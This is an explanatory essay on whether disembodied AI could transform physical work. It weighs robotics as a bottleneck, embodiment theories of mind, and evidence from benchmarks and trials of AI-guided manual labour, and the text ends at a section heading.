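# Can AI without a body transform physical work? Robotics as a possible bottleneck

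## What is the question, and which terms does it turn on?

Artificial intelligence has advanced fastest at work that people do on computers, such as writing software, drafting documents and proving theorems. Farming, manufacturing, construction and repair also require moving, joining and reshaping matter, so an AI needs either a body or people to do the physical work for it. Researchers disagree about how much this would hold AI back. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots will proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work. Rodney Brooks, an eminent roboticist, doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn general manual skills, because human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch that the robots' makers do not try to reproduce. Binder responds to him in a longer essay,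 *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. If Brooks is right, robotics could be a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs does little to raise output.

Suppose the pump that circulates cooling water in a chemical plant has failed. Someone has to find out why. The outlet pressure has dropped, the motor is drawing more current than usual, and the vibration record of the past few weeks points to a worn bearing. Someone also has to plan the repair, including which valves to close, how to cut the power so that nobody restarts the motor by accident, and whether the plant can run on its standby pump in the meantime. Then someone has to order a replacement with flanges and a shaft that fit. A human engineer with the plant's data and drawings and a supplier's catalogue could do nearly all of this from another country, and so could a sufficiently good AI.

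The rest of the job happens at the pump. A fitter gets to it, perhaps up a ladder and between hot pipes, and undoes bolts that may have rusted in place. The fitter then hoists the old unit out, sets the new one down and lines its shaft up with the motor's. Some of the bolts sit out of sight behind the flange, so the fitter starts their nuts by touch, feeling whether the thread has caught or crossed. At the end, the fitter turns the shaft by hand to check that nothing rubs.

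Binder draws much the same line through repair work in general. Recognising and assessing the fault is a large part of what makes repair hard to automate today, but he thinks this difficulty would matter least once an AI could reason as people do. The machine would still have to reach the fault and fix it. A rusted bolt needs force, and people push roughly three times as hard when they brace themselves as when they stand unsupported; a machine could get the same advantage by clamping itself to a frame. Binder is more worried about work done without seeing, such as on connectors behind flanges and fasteners inside cabinets, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. He expects automation to lag longest there. So the engineer's diagnosis may be easier to automate than the fitter's work behind the flange, an instance of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

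### Minds, bodies and controllers

Disembodied general intelligence is an AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely through a computer, but has no body of its own. Embodiment is having a body that senses and acts on the physical world; some theories hold that general intelligence cannot arise without it. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical motion or force, such as the motor in a robot's elbow or the motor that closes a valve. Manipulation is moving, joining or reshaping objects through contact, including everything the fitter does with bolts and gaskets.

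An AI could write faultless instructions for changing a pump and still fail to loosen a nut, because loosening the nut also depends on the controller, the software that converts what a robot senses into commands for its motors. The controller works in a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving that lets it correct its own actions. If the wrench starts to slip, for example, the arm has a fraction of a second to ease off and reseat it. Binder notes that the large models that supply high-level judgment are too slow to run the loop for quick, dexterous work, so robot companies now pair them with faster low-level control.

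In teleoperation, a person takes the controller's place and steers the robot from a distance, often through a headset. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. Most industrial robot arms instead repeat pre-programmed motions in fixed cells, and fitting one into a production line costs several times as much as the arm itself.

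Teleoperation also complicates the definition of disembodied general intelligence. People already drive vehicles, direct robots and perform surgery remotely. If those jobs count as remote work, then an AI that can do essentially all remote work can, by definition, operate a robot about as well as a person with a headset can, which settles part of the dispute. Binder accepts this. He grants that the definition could exclude machine operation and cover only "programming and paperwork", but he thinks an AI that could do those and not operate machines is unlikely, because doing all remote cognitive work already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

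That is a forecast about which abilities will arrive together, and it could be wrong. An AI might take over accountancy, law and software, and so automate the great majority of remote jobs, but still be too poor at steering a robot arm in real time to do the remote jobs that matter for the pump. Even on Binder's reading, the definition implies less than it seems to. Driving a robot by headset is currently slow and clumsy, so an AI that only matched the person in the headset would still fall well short of the fitter.

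Direct tests of remote work suggest that no current AI fits the definition. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects on which human judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that Anthropic's Fable 5 met the professional standard on 15.8% of these projects, up from 2.5% for the best system less than a year before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

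Companies have begun to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI, although it had nearly completed the organisation's test of unfamiliar puzzle games in one of two set-ups.

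Part of this disagreement is about what AGI means, and several of the competing definitions exclude physical work. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and he explicitly excludes the physical world. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition, said on Science Friday's *What is AGI* that ChatGPT is not going to fix anyone's plumbing, so people who want to claim human-level AI separate cognitive tasks from physical ones. ARC Prize has a more demanding definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Read literally, that includes physical skills such as a fitter's.

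### What "robotics is the bottleneck" can mean

If the plant had no fitter but had an AI that could do every remote part of the job, some people would say that robotics was the bottleneck. They could mean any of three shortages, and each implies a different delay.

Perhaps nobody knows how to build a suitable robot. The plant would need an affordable machine that fits between the pipes, survives heat and dirt, feels a thread catch and does not break down every week. If part of that is beyond present engineering, the delay will last as long as the research takes, which nobody can predict. An AI could speed up the design work, but somebody would still have to build prototypes and test them until they wear out. Binder's essay is mostly about this possibility. He asks whether, given AGI, people would know what machines to build to replace human labour, and concludes that they probably would.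 He guesses that if the world had to automate everything today, it would fail at a few percent of the tasks in physical production, mainly blind work by feel, routing floppy things such as cables, and the most dexterous manipulation. A larger share would be possible but awkward to automate. He acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and says that for construction he has not graded the tasks one by one, as a rigorous method would require.

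A different claim is that the body exists but nothing can control it well. The delay would then come from software, and it could be close to zero if the advances that produce general AI also produce good controllers. The roboticist Eric Jang took that position in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024). He wrote that the hardware was ready, and that anyone who accepts that language models and robots pose the same engineering and infrastructure problems should expect disembodied and robotic AGI at roughly the same time. His conclusion depends on that premise. If a controller needs long experience of physical contact that text and video can't supply, the delay is the time it takes to gather that experience.

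Teleoperation is one way to tell whether a robot's body or its controller is inadequate. If a person at the controls can make a robot change the pump, the body is good enough and the robot lacks an adequate controller. Binder uses this reasoning when he cites a Wall Street Journal trial of NEO, a humanoid robot from the company 1X, in which a remote operator in a headset loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from a fridge and folded laundry. Such a success shows that the body can do the task, at least once. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the cause may be the robot's hand, the operator's view or the lack of touch feedback to the operator's fingers, so demonstrations reveal little about the limits of the hardware.

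The two shortages also make each other worse. Companies have had little reason to build bodies that no software could use. Binder says there is no general construction robot because it would sit idle without a controller smart enough to run it. He and Jang both doubt that robotics will be much of an obstacle. Jang thought the hardware already existed, while Binder thinks that many of the bodies have yet to be engineered and that the engineering will be ordinary.

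Or there may be too few robots. Even if engineers had a proven design and a good controller, a plant could still have to wait for its robots to be built. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped a little over five thousand humanoids in 2025, by Binder's account, and many millions would be needed. This delay is the easiest to estimate because it depends on factories, materials and money, which people have long experience with. Binder estimates it at several years and not much longer, and argues that making millions of robots a year would take only a fraction of the industrial capacity that now makes cars.

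How long the plant waits in total depends on whether these delays overlap, so people who agree that robotics is the bottleneck can still disagree by decades about the length of the wait. Binder expects engineers to improve the designs while factories are already producing robots, with AI operators reporting what goes wrong, so design work adds little time beyond the years of manufacturing. That works if early robots are useful enough to be worth making in bulk. But if they lack something basic, such as a durable fingertip that can feel, factories could produce millions of robots that still cannot change the pump. For jobs like that, production of capable robots has to wait for the invention, so the two delays add up.

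### From thought to physical effect

An AI's thinking could change something physical in four ways, and only one of them requires robots.

The AI can instruct people. For example, a worker who has never changed a pump could wear a camera and an earpiece while the AI tells them which bolt comes next, which wrench to use and when to stop. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, outlines how physical output might grow once robots and factories can build more of themselves, with AI-directed human labour as the first stage. Binder also expects AI direction to make people productive at unfamiliar manual tasks with little training. Instruction replaces the fitter's knowledge, though perhaps not their manual skill, and the number of available workers still limits how much work gets done.

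It can also run machines that are already connected to a computer. In the plant, it could start the standby pump, close the motorised valves and slow production until the repair is done. Elsewhere, it could run machine tools, cranes and trucks in the same way. Their operators mostly provide perception and control signals, which sensors and an AI could provide instead, although none of the machines listed here can undo the flange.

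Designing better products and processes changes the job itself. Binder describes modules that slide onto locating pins and join through fittings a machine can mate, so the shape of the parts aligns them and nobody has to do it by feel. A fairly crude robot could pull a failed pump off a base like that and send it to a bench for repair. Current models already do some design work. Axios reports that OpenAI says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and model an animated car transmission. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's 3D model of an engagement ring much better than earlier attempts but still not professional. Redesign helps most in plants nobody has built yet, because the existing pump stays bolted down behind its pipes until someone replaces the whole installation.

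Last, the AI can control new robots, which is usually the route people mean when they discuss a "bottleneck". In announcements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and that the model's skill extends to tasks on which it was never explicitly trained. These are the company's demonstrations of its own product, and a selected video does not show how often the robots failed. A bottle cap is also light, clean and in plain view, so unscrewing it involves none of the rust, force or blind reaching that make the pump a hard job.

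## Does general intelligence need a body?

A disembodied general intelligence is possible only if a mind can exist without a body, which several philosophers and roboticists have denied. If they are right, the AI in the chemical plant could never understand the fault, so it would fail before the physical repair began. Other writers who stress embodiment mean something weaker, and three claims are easily confused. The strongest is that thinking partly consists of bodily activity, so a system without a body lacks part of the thinking itself. The second is that a mind can acquire intelligence only by acting through a body, even if it could manage without one afterwards. The weakest, which someone can accept while rejecting the other two, is that certain skills, such as starting a nut by touch, need data that only a body supplies.

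### Is thinking partly something the body does?

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suspected that a brain in a bottle could not respond to new kinds of situation, because being in a situation might depend on practical activity as well as on a flexible nervous system. He argued that people perceive wholes before parts. They see the front of a house as the front of something with a back. The same haze on an apple looks like dust if they think the apple is wax, and like moisture if they think it is fresh. The programs of his day, by contrast, had to build a whole from separately defined details. Dreyfus attributed the human ability to anticipate the whole to the body, and he thought no rule-following program could reproduce it, even on a computer with wheels and manipulators.

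Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They described cognition as "enaction", meaning that a creature's history of bodily action shapes both its mind and the world it perceives. Colour was one of their main examples. The colours a creature sees depend on both its visual system and the light, so they denied that the mind just copies colours that already exist in the world.

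People use action to think. Experienced players of Tetris, the falling-block game, turn a piece on the screen to find out where it fits, and they solve the problem faster that way, according to Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain*. But software can also turn the piece, and it doesn't need a body to do so. The finding is better evidence that thought is linked to action than that intelligence needs a body.

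Dreyfus relied heavily on pattern recognition to make his case, and later progress has counted against him. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that would type out what people said to it. Phones now do this. They use neural networks that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so his criticism of rule-based programs seems perceptive. But these networks have no bodies, and he had argued that only embodied beings could do this kind of processing. According to *Mind Over Machine*, Dreyfus did not think AI was impossible in principle, but he thought a human-like intelligence would need a body and a society roughly like ours. But an AI without either could still work out why a pump has lost pressure.

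Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers on the other side of this dispute, did not mention a body in their account of what intelligence requires. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a "physical symbol system" has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change and destroy expressions. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a system of this kind. By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. "Physical" means only that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build it, so a general-purpose computer already comes close to qualifying.

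Newell and Simon still tied symbols to the world. By their definition, an expression designates an object only if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. A symbol for the standby pump therefore needs some link to the pump, though a cable to its pressure gauge would presumably be enough. They also offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could prove false. Language models now give some reason to doubt that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence, because engineers train them as networks of numbers without building in symbolic rules.

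Functionalism, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, gives a more general reason to think that intelligence doesn't require living tissue. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Silicon could fill that role as well as neurons. But the role normally includes sensory input and behavioural output, so functionalists can accept that a machine could think and still disagree about how much contact with the world it would need.

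In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. He argues that it could still judge that one plus one is two. We can conceive of such a being, he says, and what we can conceive is possible unless something defeats that inference. He then looks for theories that would defeat it by showing that all thought is partly sensory or bodily. He finds much better evidence that some thought depends on the senses or the body than that all of it does. The concept of red may well include something sensory, but the concept of two probably doesn't.

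Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive, and a critic can reject the inference from conceivability to possibility. The distinction between weak and strong versions matters more here, and it doesn't depend on that inference. Even if thoughts about dancing have a bodily component, that is no reason to expect one in thoughts about accounts or pressure curves.

*Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports that five people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand actions about as well as people with typical arms did. Some embodied theories predict that they would do badly, because they hold that we understand a hand movement by silently rehearsing it in our own motor system. The group was small, and all five could see and had the rest of their bodies,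 so the result only rules out a need for the matching limb.

Chalmers knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention as a possible case, lost her sight and hearing after birth and kept touch, taste, smell and the bodily senses. So humans may well need a body to acquire intelligence, even if particular thoughts contain nothing bodily.

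### Can a mind learn from words alone?

Rodney Brooks turned the claim about learning into a programme for building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that building an intelligent system requires grounding its representations in the physical world. Grounding requires sensors and actuators, and he dismissed typed input and output as ungrounded. He also thought that robots needed much less internal description of the world than his colleagues supposed, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can consult it directly if it senses it properly and often enough.

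Brooks's robot Allen had a layered control system. One layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, so Allen would sit in the middle of a room and scurry off when someone approached. A layer above that made it wander, and another made it head for distant places, while the avoidance layer kept running underneath. Critics thought Brooks rejected all inner representation. He complained about this reading in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his best-known paper. He was arguing against the objective, all-purpose model of the world that classical AI expected a robot to have.

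Brooks's main argument for starting with bodies comes from evolution. By his chronology, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and expert reasoning are rather simple to add once a creature can move around and react. He considered the possibility that symbols were the breakthrough and that engineers can skip the early stages, but rejected it because symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than physically grounded ones. That may have been a fair judgment of the mobile robots of 1990, but it doesn't show that reasoning requires mobility. Engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to start with creatures that can keep themselves alive.

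An early reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed studying intelligent agents in operating systems and databases. These are real environments where a program can act and observe the results, without researchers first having to solve the mechanics of perception and movement. Brooks still holds his view, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes that Brooks has spent much of his career on the idea that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world.

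The other classic objection to learning from words is that words alone can't supply meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares a program that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a cup of tea. On this view, the program's output has meaning only for the people who read it.

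Harnad's remedy was to connect a basic set of symbols to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, he thought the senses first produce "iconic" representations, which are analogue traces of what reaches the eye or the skin. The mind then reduces these to "categorical" representations, which keep the features needed to tell one kind of thing from another. The names for those categories are connected to the world, and the rest of language can build on them. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

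Researchers disagree about whether the symbol grounding problem applies to language models. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, which is built from explicit symbols and rules. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls the problem ill-posed because it inherits a mistaken view of symbols from the theory it attacks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), by contrast, treats text as ungrounded in the same way as any other symbol.

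Chalmers cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues that suggest a model can learn useful representations of colour and space from text alone, which should not be possible if text is as empty as the Chinese dictionary. Models trained on text about colours and directions arranged them in nearly the same pattern as models that also had images. In such a pattern, orange would lie between red and yellow, for example, and left would lie opposite right. Chalmers also points out that GPT-4 did about equally well on standardised exams with and without the ability to process images.

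Text evidently preserves a lot of the structure that its writers got from their senses. Chalmers regards this as a sort of indirect grounding. The name "Obama", for example, reaches a model through a chain of speakers and writers that began with the man himself. This grounding has limits that matter in a plant, where a model can represent how directions relate to each other but can't locate a hidden bolt until a sensor fixes the position of the flange and the hand.

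So Brooks was wrong to dismiss typed input, at least for reasoning. It is harder to say what language models imply for the broader claim that intelligence comes from acting through a body. People with bodies wrote the text, so a defender of that claim can say the models inherited the results of those people's experience. Philosophers may care whether this counts as acquiring intelligence or borrowing it, but the answer doesn't change the diagnosis the plant manager gets.

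### Acting without a body

An AI can also learn by acting, as Brooks recommended, while never leaving software. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a formal measure of intelligence on this kind of exchange. They began with an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent receives an observation and a reward, chooses an action, receives another observation and reward, and so on. Its intelligence is

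$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
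- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards after weighting.

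An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Because the sum runs over every environment, doing well in many of them raises the score far more than excelling at one thing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that excelled at chess, scores below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter meant the measure as a definition and left practical tests for later.

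Legg and Hutter's formula requires observation and action, since an agent that never sent or received a signal would have nothing to score, but it does not require a body. They wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, robots and "disembodied systems such as chat-bots", and they place no restriction on the sensors or actuators, so the agent could be a person pressing keys.

This generality makes Legg and Hutter's measure a poor guide to manual work. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. Legg and Hutter say this is not a serious restriction, which may be true for defining intelligence, but it is very serious for a robot's controller. Dividing time into short steps wouldn't help, because the formula still doesn't limit how long the agent can compute between steps.

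The weights cause a further difficulty because environments with longer descriptions count for less. A description of one particular pump room, with its rust, flexing pipes and worn threads, would be very long, so an agent could fail there and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Any replacement would have to set how much plumbing counts relative to puzzles, and mathematics alone can't settle that.

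ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, is a practical test related to this measure. Players get no instructions and have to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan. The revised version of ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness, which is the one to use for comparing companies, lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

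Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on the Provider Adapter harness Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Astra kept track of the games in its own compact algebraic shorthand.

These results are strong evidence that a system without a body can learn by acting. They don't show that it could acquire all its intelligence that way, because Astra had already been trained before it played the games. The games also allow the player unlimited time between moves, and their mechanics are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When a wrench slips off a rusted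 nut, a robot's controller has less time to respond than Astra had, and it can't rely on the same motion having the same effect twice.

### Which skills need a body's data?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models lack something basic about the physical world. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that the models' knowledge "begins and ends with more words". Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has often argued that a small child takes in as much data through the eyes in a few years as the largest models get from their training text, which would take a person many lifetimes to read. He would rather train systems on video and other sensory data to predict what happens next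 in the world.

LeCun's objection is mainly to text as a source of data, and it leaves open whether an AI needs a body of its own. Cameras could supply much of the data he wants. The objection also applied better to text-only models than it does to the current leading systems, many of which take in images. If he meant that such systems cannot form a working model of an unfamiliar world, Astra's games are a counterexample, though those worlds are very simple. His objection is stronger for physical contact, because video of a fitter shows the wrench turning but doesn't record how hard the fitter pushes or what the thread feels like as it catches.

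A famous experiment on kittens suggests that watching alone can fail to teach some skills. *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) describes kittens raised in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten of each pair walked around and pulled the apparatus, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same scene. The walkers learned to guide their movements by sight. The riders did not avoid an apparent drop or properly put out their paws to meet an approaching surface, although they recovered within days once they could move freely. Varela, Thompson and Rosch cite the study in support of their theory of mind, but its most direct finding is the narrower one that the riders lacked a skill of control, which depended on connecting their own movements with what they saw.

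The difference between thinking and controlling a body is even clearer in an adult who loses the sense of touch. At nineteen, Ian Waterman lost all touch and sense of position below the neck after an illness. In *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991), the neurologist Jonathan Cole describes how Waterman's muscles still worked and his intelligence was intact, but he could not at first control his movements. He gradually taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and concentrating on each action, so he could fall if the lights went out. His case provides little evidence about how intelligence develops, because he had nineteen years of normal sensation before the illness. It does show that good reasoning cannot simply replace missing signals from the body, and that another sense can partly replace them but takes a lot of attention.

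Chalmers similarly concedes that his pure thinker could have a theory of cycling but would not know how to ride a bicycle. A being that also had language could learn far more about the world, but it would still not fully grasp concepts of bodily action.

A body's physical design can also reduce the work its controller has to do, a point Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard develop in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2007). Some two-legged machines can walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because the lengths and weights of their legs produce the gait. A soft fingertip moulds itself to an object, so the controller doesn't have to calculate the exact position of every joint. How much skill a controller needs, and how much data it needs to learn that skill, therefore depend partly on the body it controls.

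### What each account predicts about physical work

If all thinking partly consists of bodily activity, then robotics is not the bottleneck in the sense the dispute assumes, because general intelligence cannot exist without a body. An AI without a body would fail at diagnosing the pump and planning the repair, as well as at undoing the bolts. On Dreyfus's version of this account, even connecting the computer to a robot would not help unless the result had something like a human body and a human life. But existing AI systems already do so much mathematics and programming that the account is not plausible for all thought.

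If intelligence can only be acquired by acting through a body, capable robots should arrive before general AI, or at least along with it. There could then be no long period in which AI directs people's manual work while robots catch up. So far, however, AI reasoning has advanced ahead of robotics, and the most capable reasoning has come from systems trained mainly on human records.

The claim about skills predicts the kind of gap Binder expects between diagnosis and work done by feel, without seeing. An embodied account could then be true of plumbing even if it is false of mathematics. Robots might not have to collect all their experience of contact themselves, since some of it could come from people, simulations or existing models. Chalmers reports recent work that adapted text-trained models for bodily action with surprisingly little further training, which would suggest a shorter gap.

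Someone can think that a mind doesn't need a body and still not expect manual work to end soon. Newell and Simon claimed appropriate behaviour in any real situation only "within some limits of speed and complexity", and a controller has to work inside those limits. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't predict anything about the pump. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Simon forecast that automating a flexible central nervous system would become feasible long before automating equally flexible senses, hands and legs. He also thought that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed decades ago, but he may have been right that the nervous system would be automated before the senses and limbs.

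## How much can AI do through people and through machines that already exist?

If Simon was right about the order, there will be a period when AI can think as well as people but robots still can't do most manual jobs. During that time, an AI could direct people and run machines that already take commands from a computer. If a lot of work can get done this way, the limits of robots would delay AI's physical effects much less than they seem to.

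### Where a tenfold gain would come from

Davidson and Hadshar's first stage depends on how inefficient physical work is today. Some workers get far more done than others, some firms organise the same work far better than others, and even the best workers may fall short of what a human body could do. They think AI could close much of this gap without any advance in robotics. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so an AI could watch each action and suggest the next. The AI would also use the recordings to improve the process across a factory or an industry, and on complicated projects it would keep track of everyone and adjust the plan as work progressed. On the pump job, the crane would arrive just after the valves closed, and the fitter wouldn't be sent the wrong gasket and have to walk back to the store.

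They estimate that direction by AI could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure they get by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | Studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Studies of firms, in which those two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
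| More manual workers | about 2 times | A guess about how many people would move from office jobs to manual ones |
| Total | about 10 times | The product of the three, which is 12, rounded down |

Only the differences between workers and between firms are measured. Some people and firms produce much more than others, but that doesn't mean good instructions would bring the rest up to their level. A fitter may be fast because of twenty years of practice, and a firm may be productive because it owns newer machines. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for the machines. AI without advanced robotics would be slow to improve equipment, so they count a firm as very good at two standard deviations above the mean, instead of the three they use for workers. But they don't correct for overlap. Productive firms presumably employ productive workers, so multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the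 improvement twice.

The total also depends heavily on the inputs. With twice as many workers, the low ends of the two measured ranges give a fivefold rise and the high ends give nearly fifteenfold. If nobody left an office for a manual job, the low figure would be about two and a half. A bigger workforce also needs equipment, so doubling the number of fitters wouldn't double the repairs in a plant with one crane. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all these numbers. They don't set a date, saying only that the change could in principle happen quite quickly, depending on how people adapt and what regulators allow.

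Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the economics of advanced AI, described a similar stage in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and with 80,000 Hours in 2024. In his version, AI takes over the thinking, former office workers do the physical work, and much of what they build is the factories and robots that later replace them. The exact multiplier therefore matters less. Even a doubling of output could make a large difference if the gain went into making robots, provided that someone knew how to make useful ones.

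### What trials of guided work have found

The best test so far of whether a language model can make inexperienced people productive at hands-on work took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five virology tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help novices learn potentially dangerous skills. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, while the other half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants got safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody showed them how to do the tasks.

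Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). In the main analysis, no individual task showed a statistically significant difference either. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

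The failure to find a difference in the main result is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. When they split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, though often not to the end.

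The most useful findings for AI-directed labour are about how people used the help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to copy from a demonstration than from a description. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, so their models had only the details these novices thought to type. Davidson and Hadshar instead envisage an AI that watches the work continuously and points out mistakes as it sees them.

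Some of the failures had little to do with manual skill. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, a gap in knowledge that stronger models may well have fixed. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have had another year of practice using it. The trial also can't show whether trained workers would gain more than novices, because they can tell when advice is wrong, or less, because they need it less. The 1.42 doesn't belong in Davidson and Hadshar's table either, because it measures the chance of eventually succeeding at a new task rather than the output per hour of someone who can already do the job.

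Older trials of headsets come closer to repair work. *Comparative Effectiveness of Augmented Reality in Object Assembly* (Tang et al., 2003) found that projecting instructions onto the workpiece cut errors by 82% when people assembled toy blocks. *Exploring the Benefits of Augmented Reality Documentation for Maintenance and Repair* (Henderson and Feiner, 2011) tested a few military mechanics in the cramped turret of an armoured vehicle. Arrows and labels in a headset helped them find the right spot faster than a fixed screen did. They still had to do the repairs by hand, though, and overall they were no faster than with the screen.

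In both headset trials, people wrote the instructions for jobs they knew in advance. An AI could in principle do better by changing the plan when, for example, a bolt turns out to be rusted. A direct test would give working fitters a current AI model with a live view of their work, then count how many repairs they finish in a month and how many of those repairs later fail. No such trial seems to be public yet.

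### Machines that are already connected

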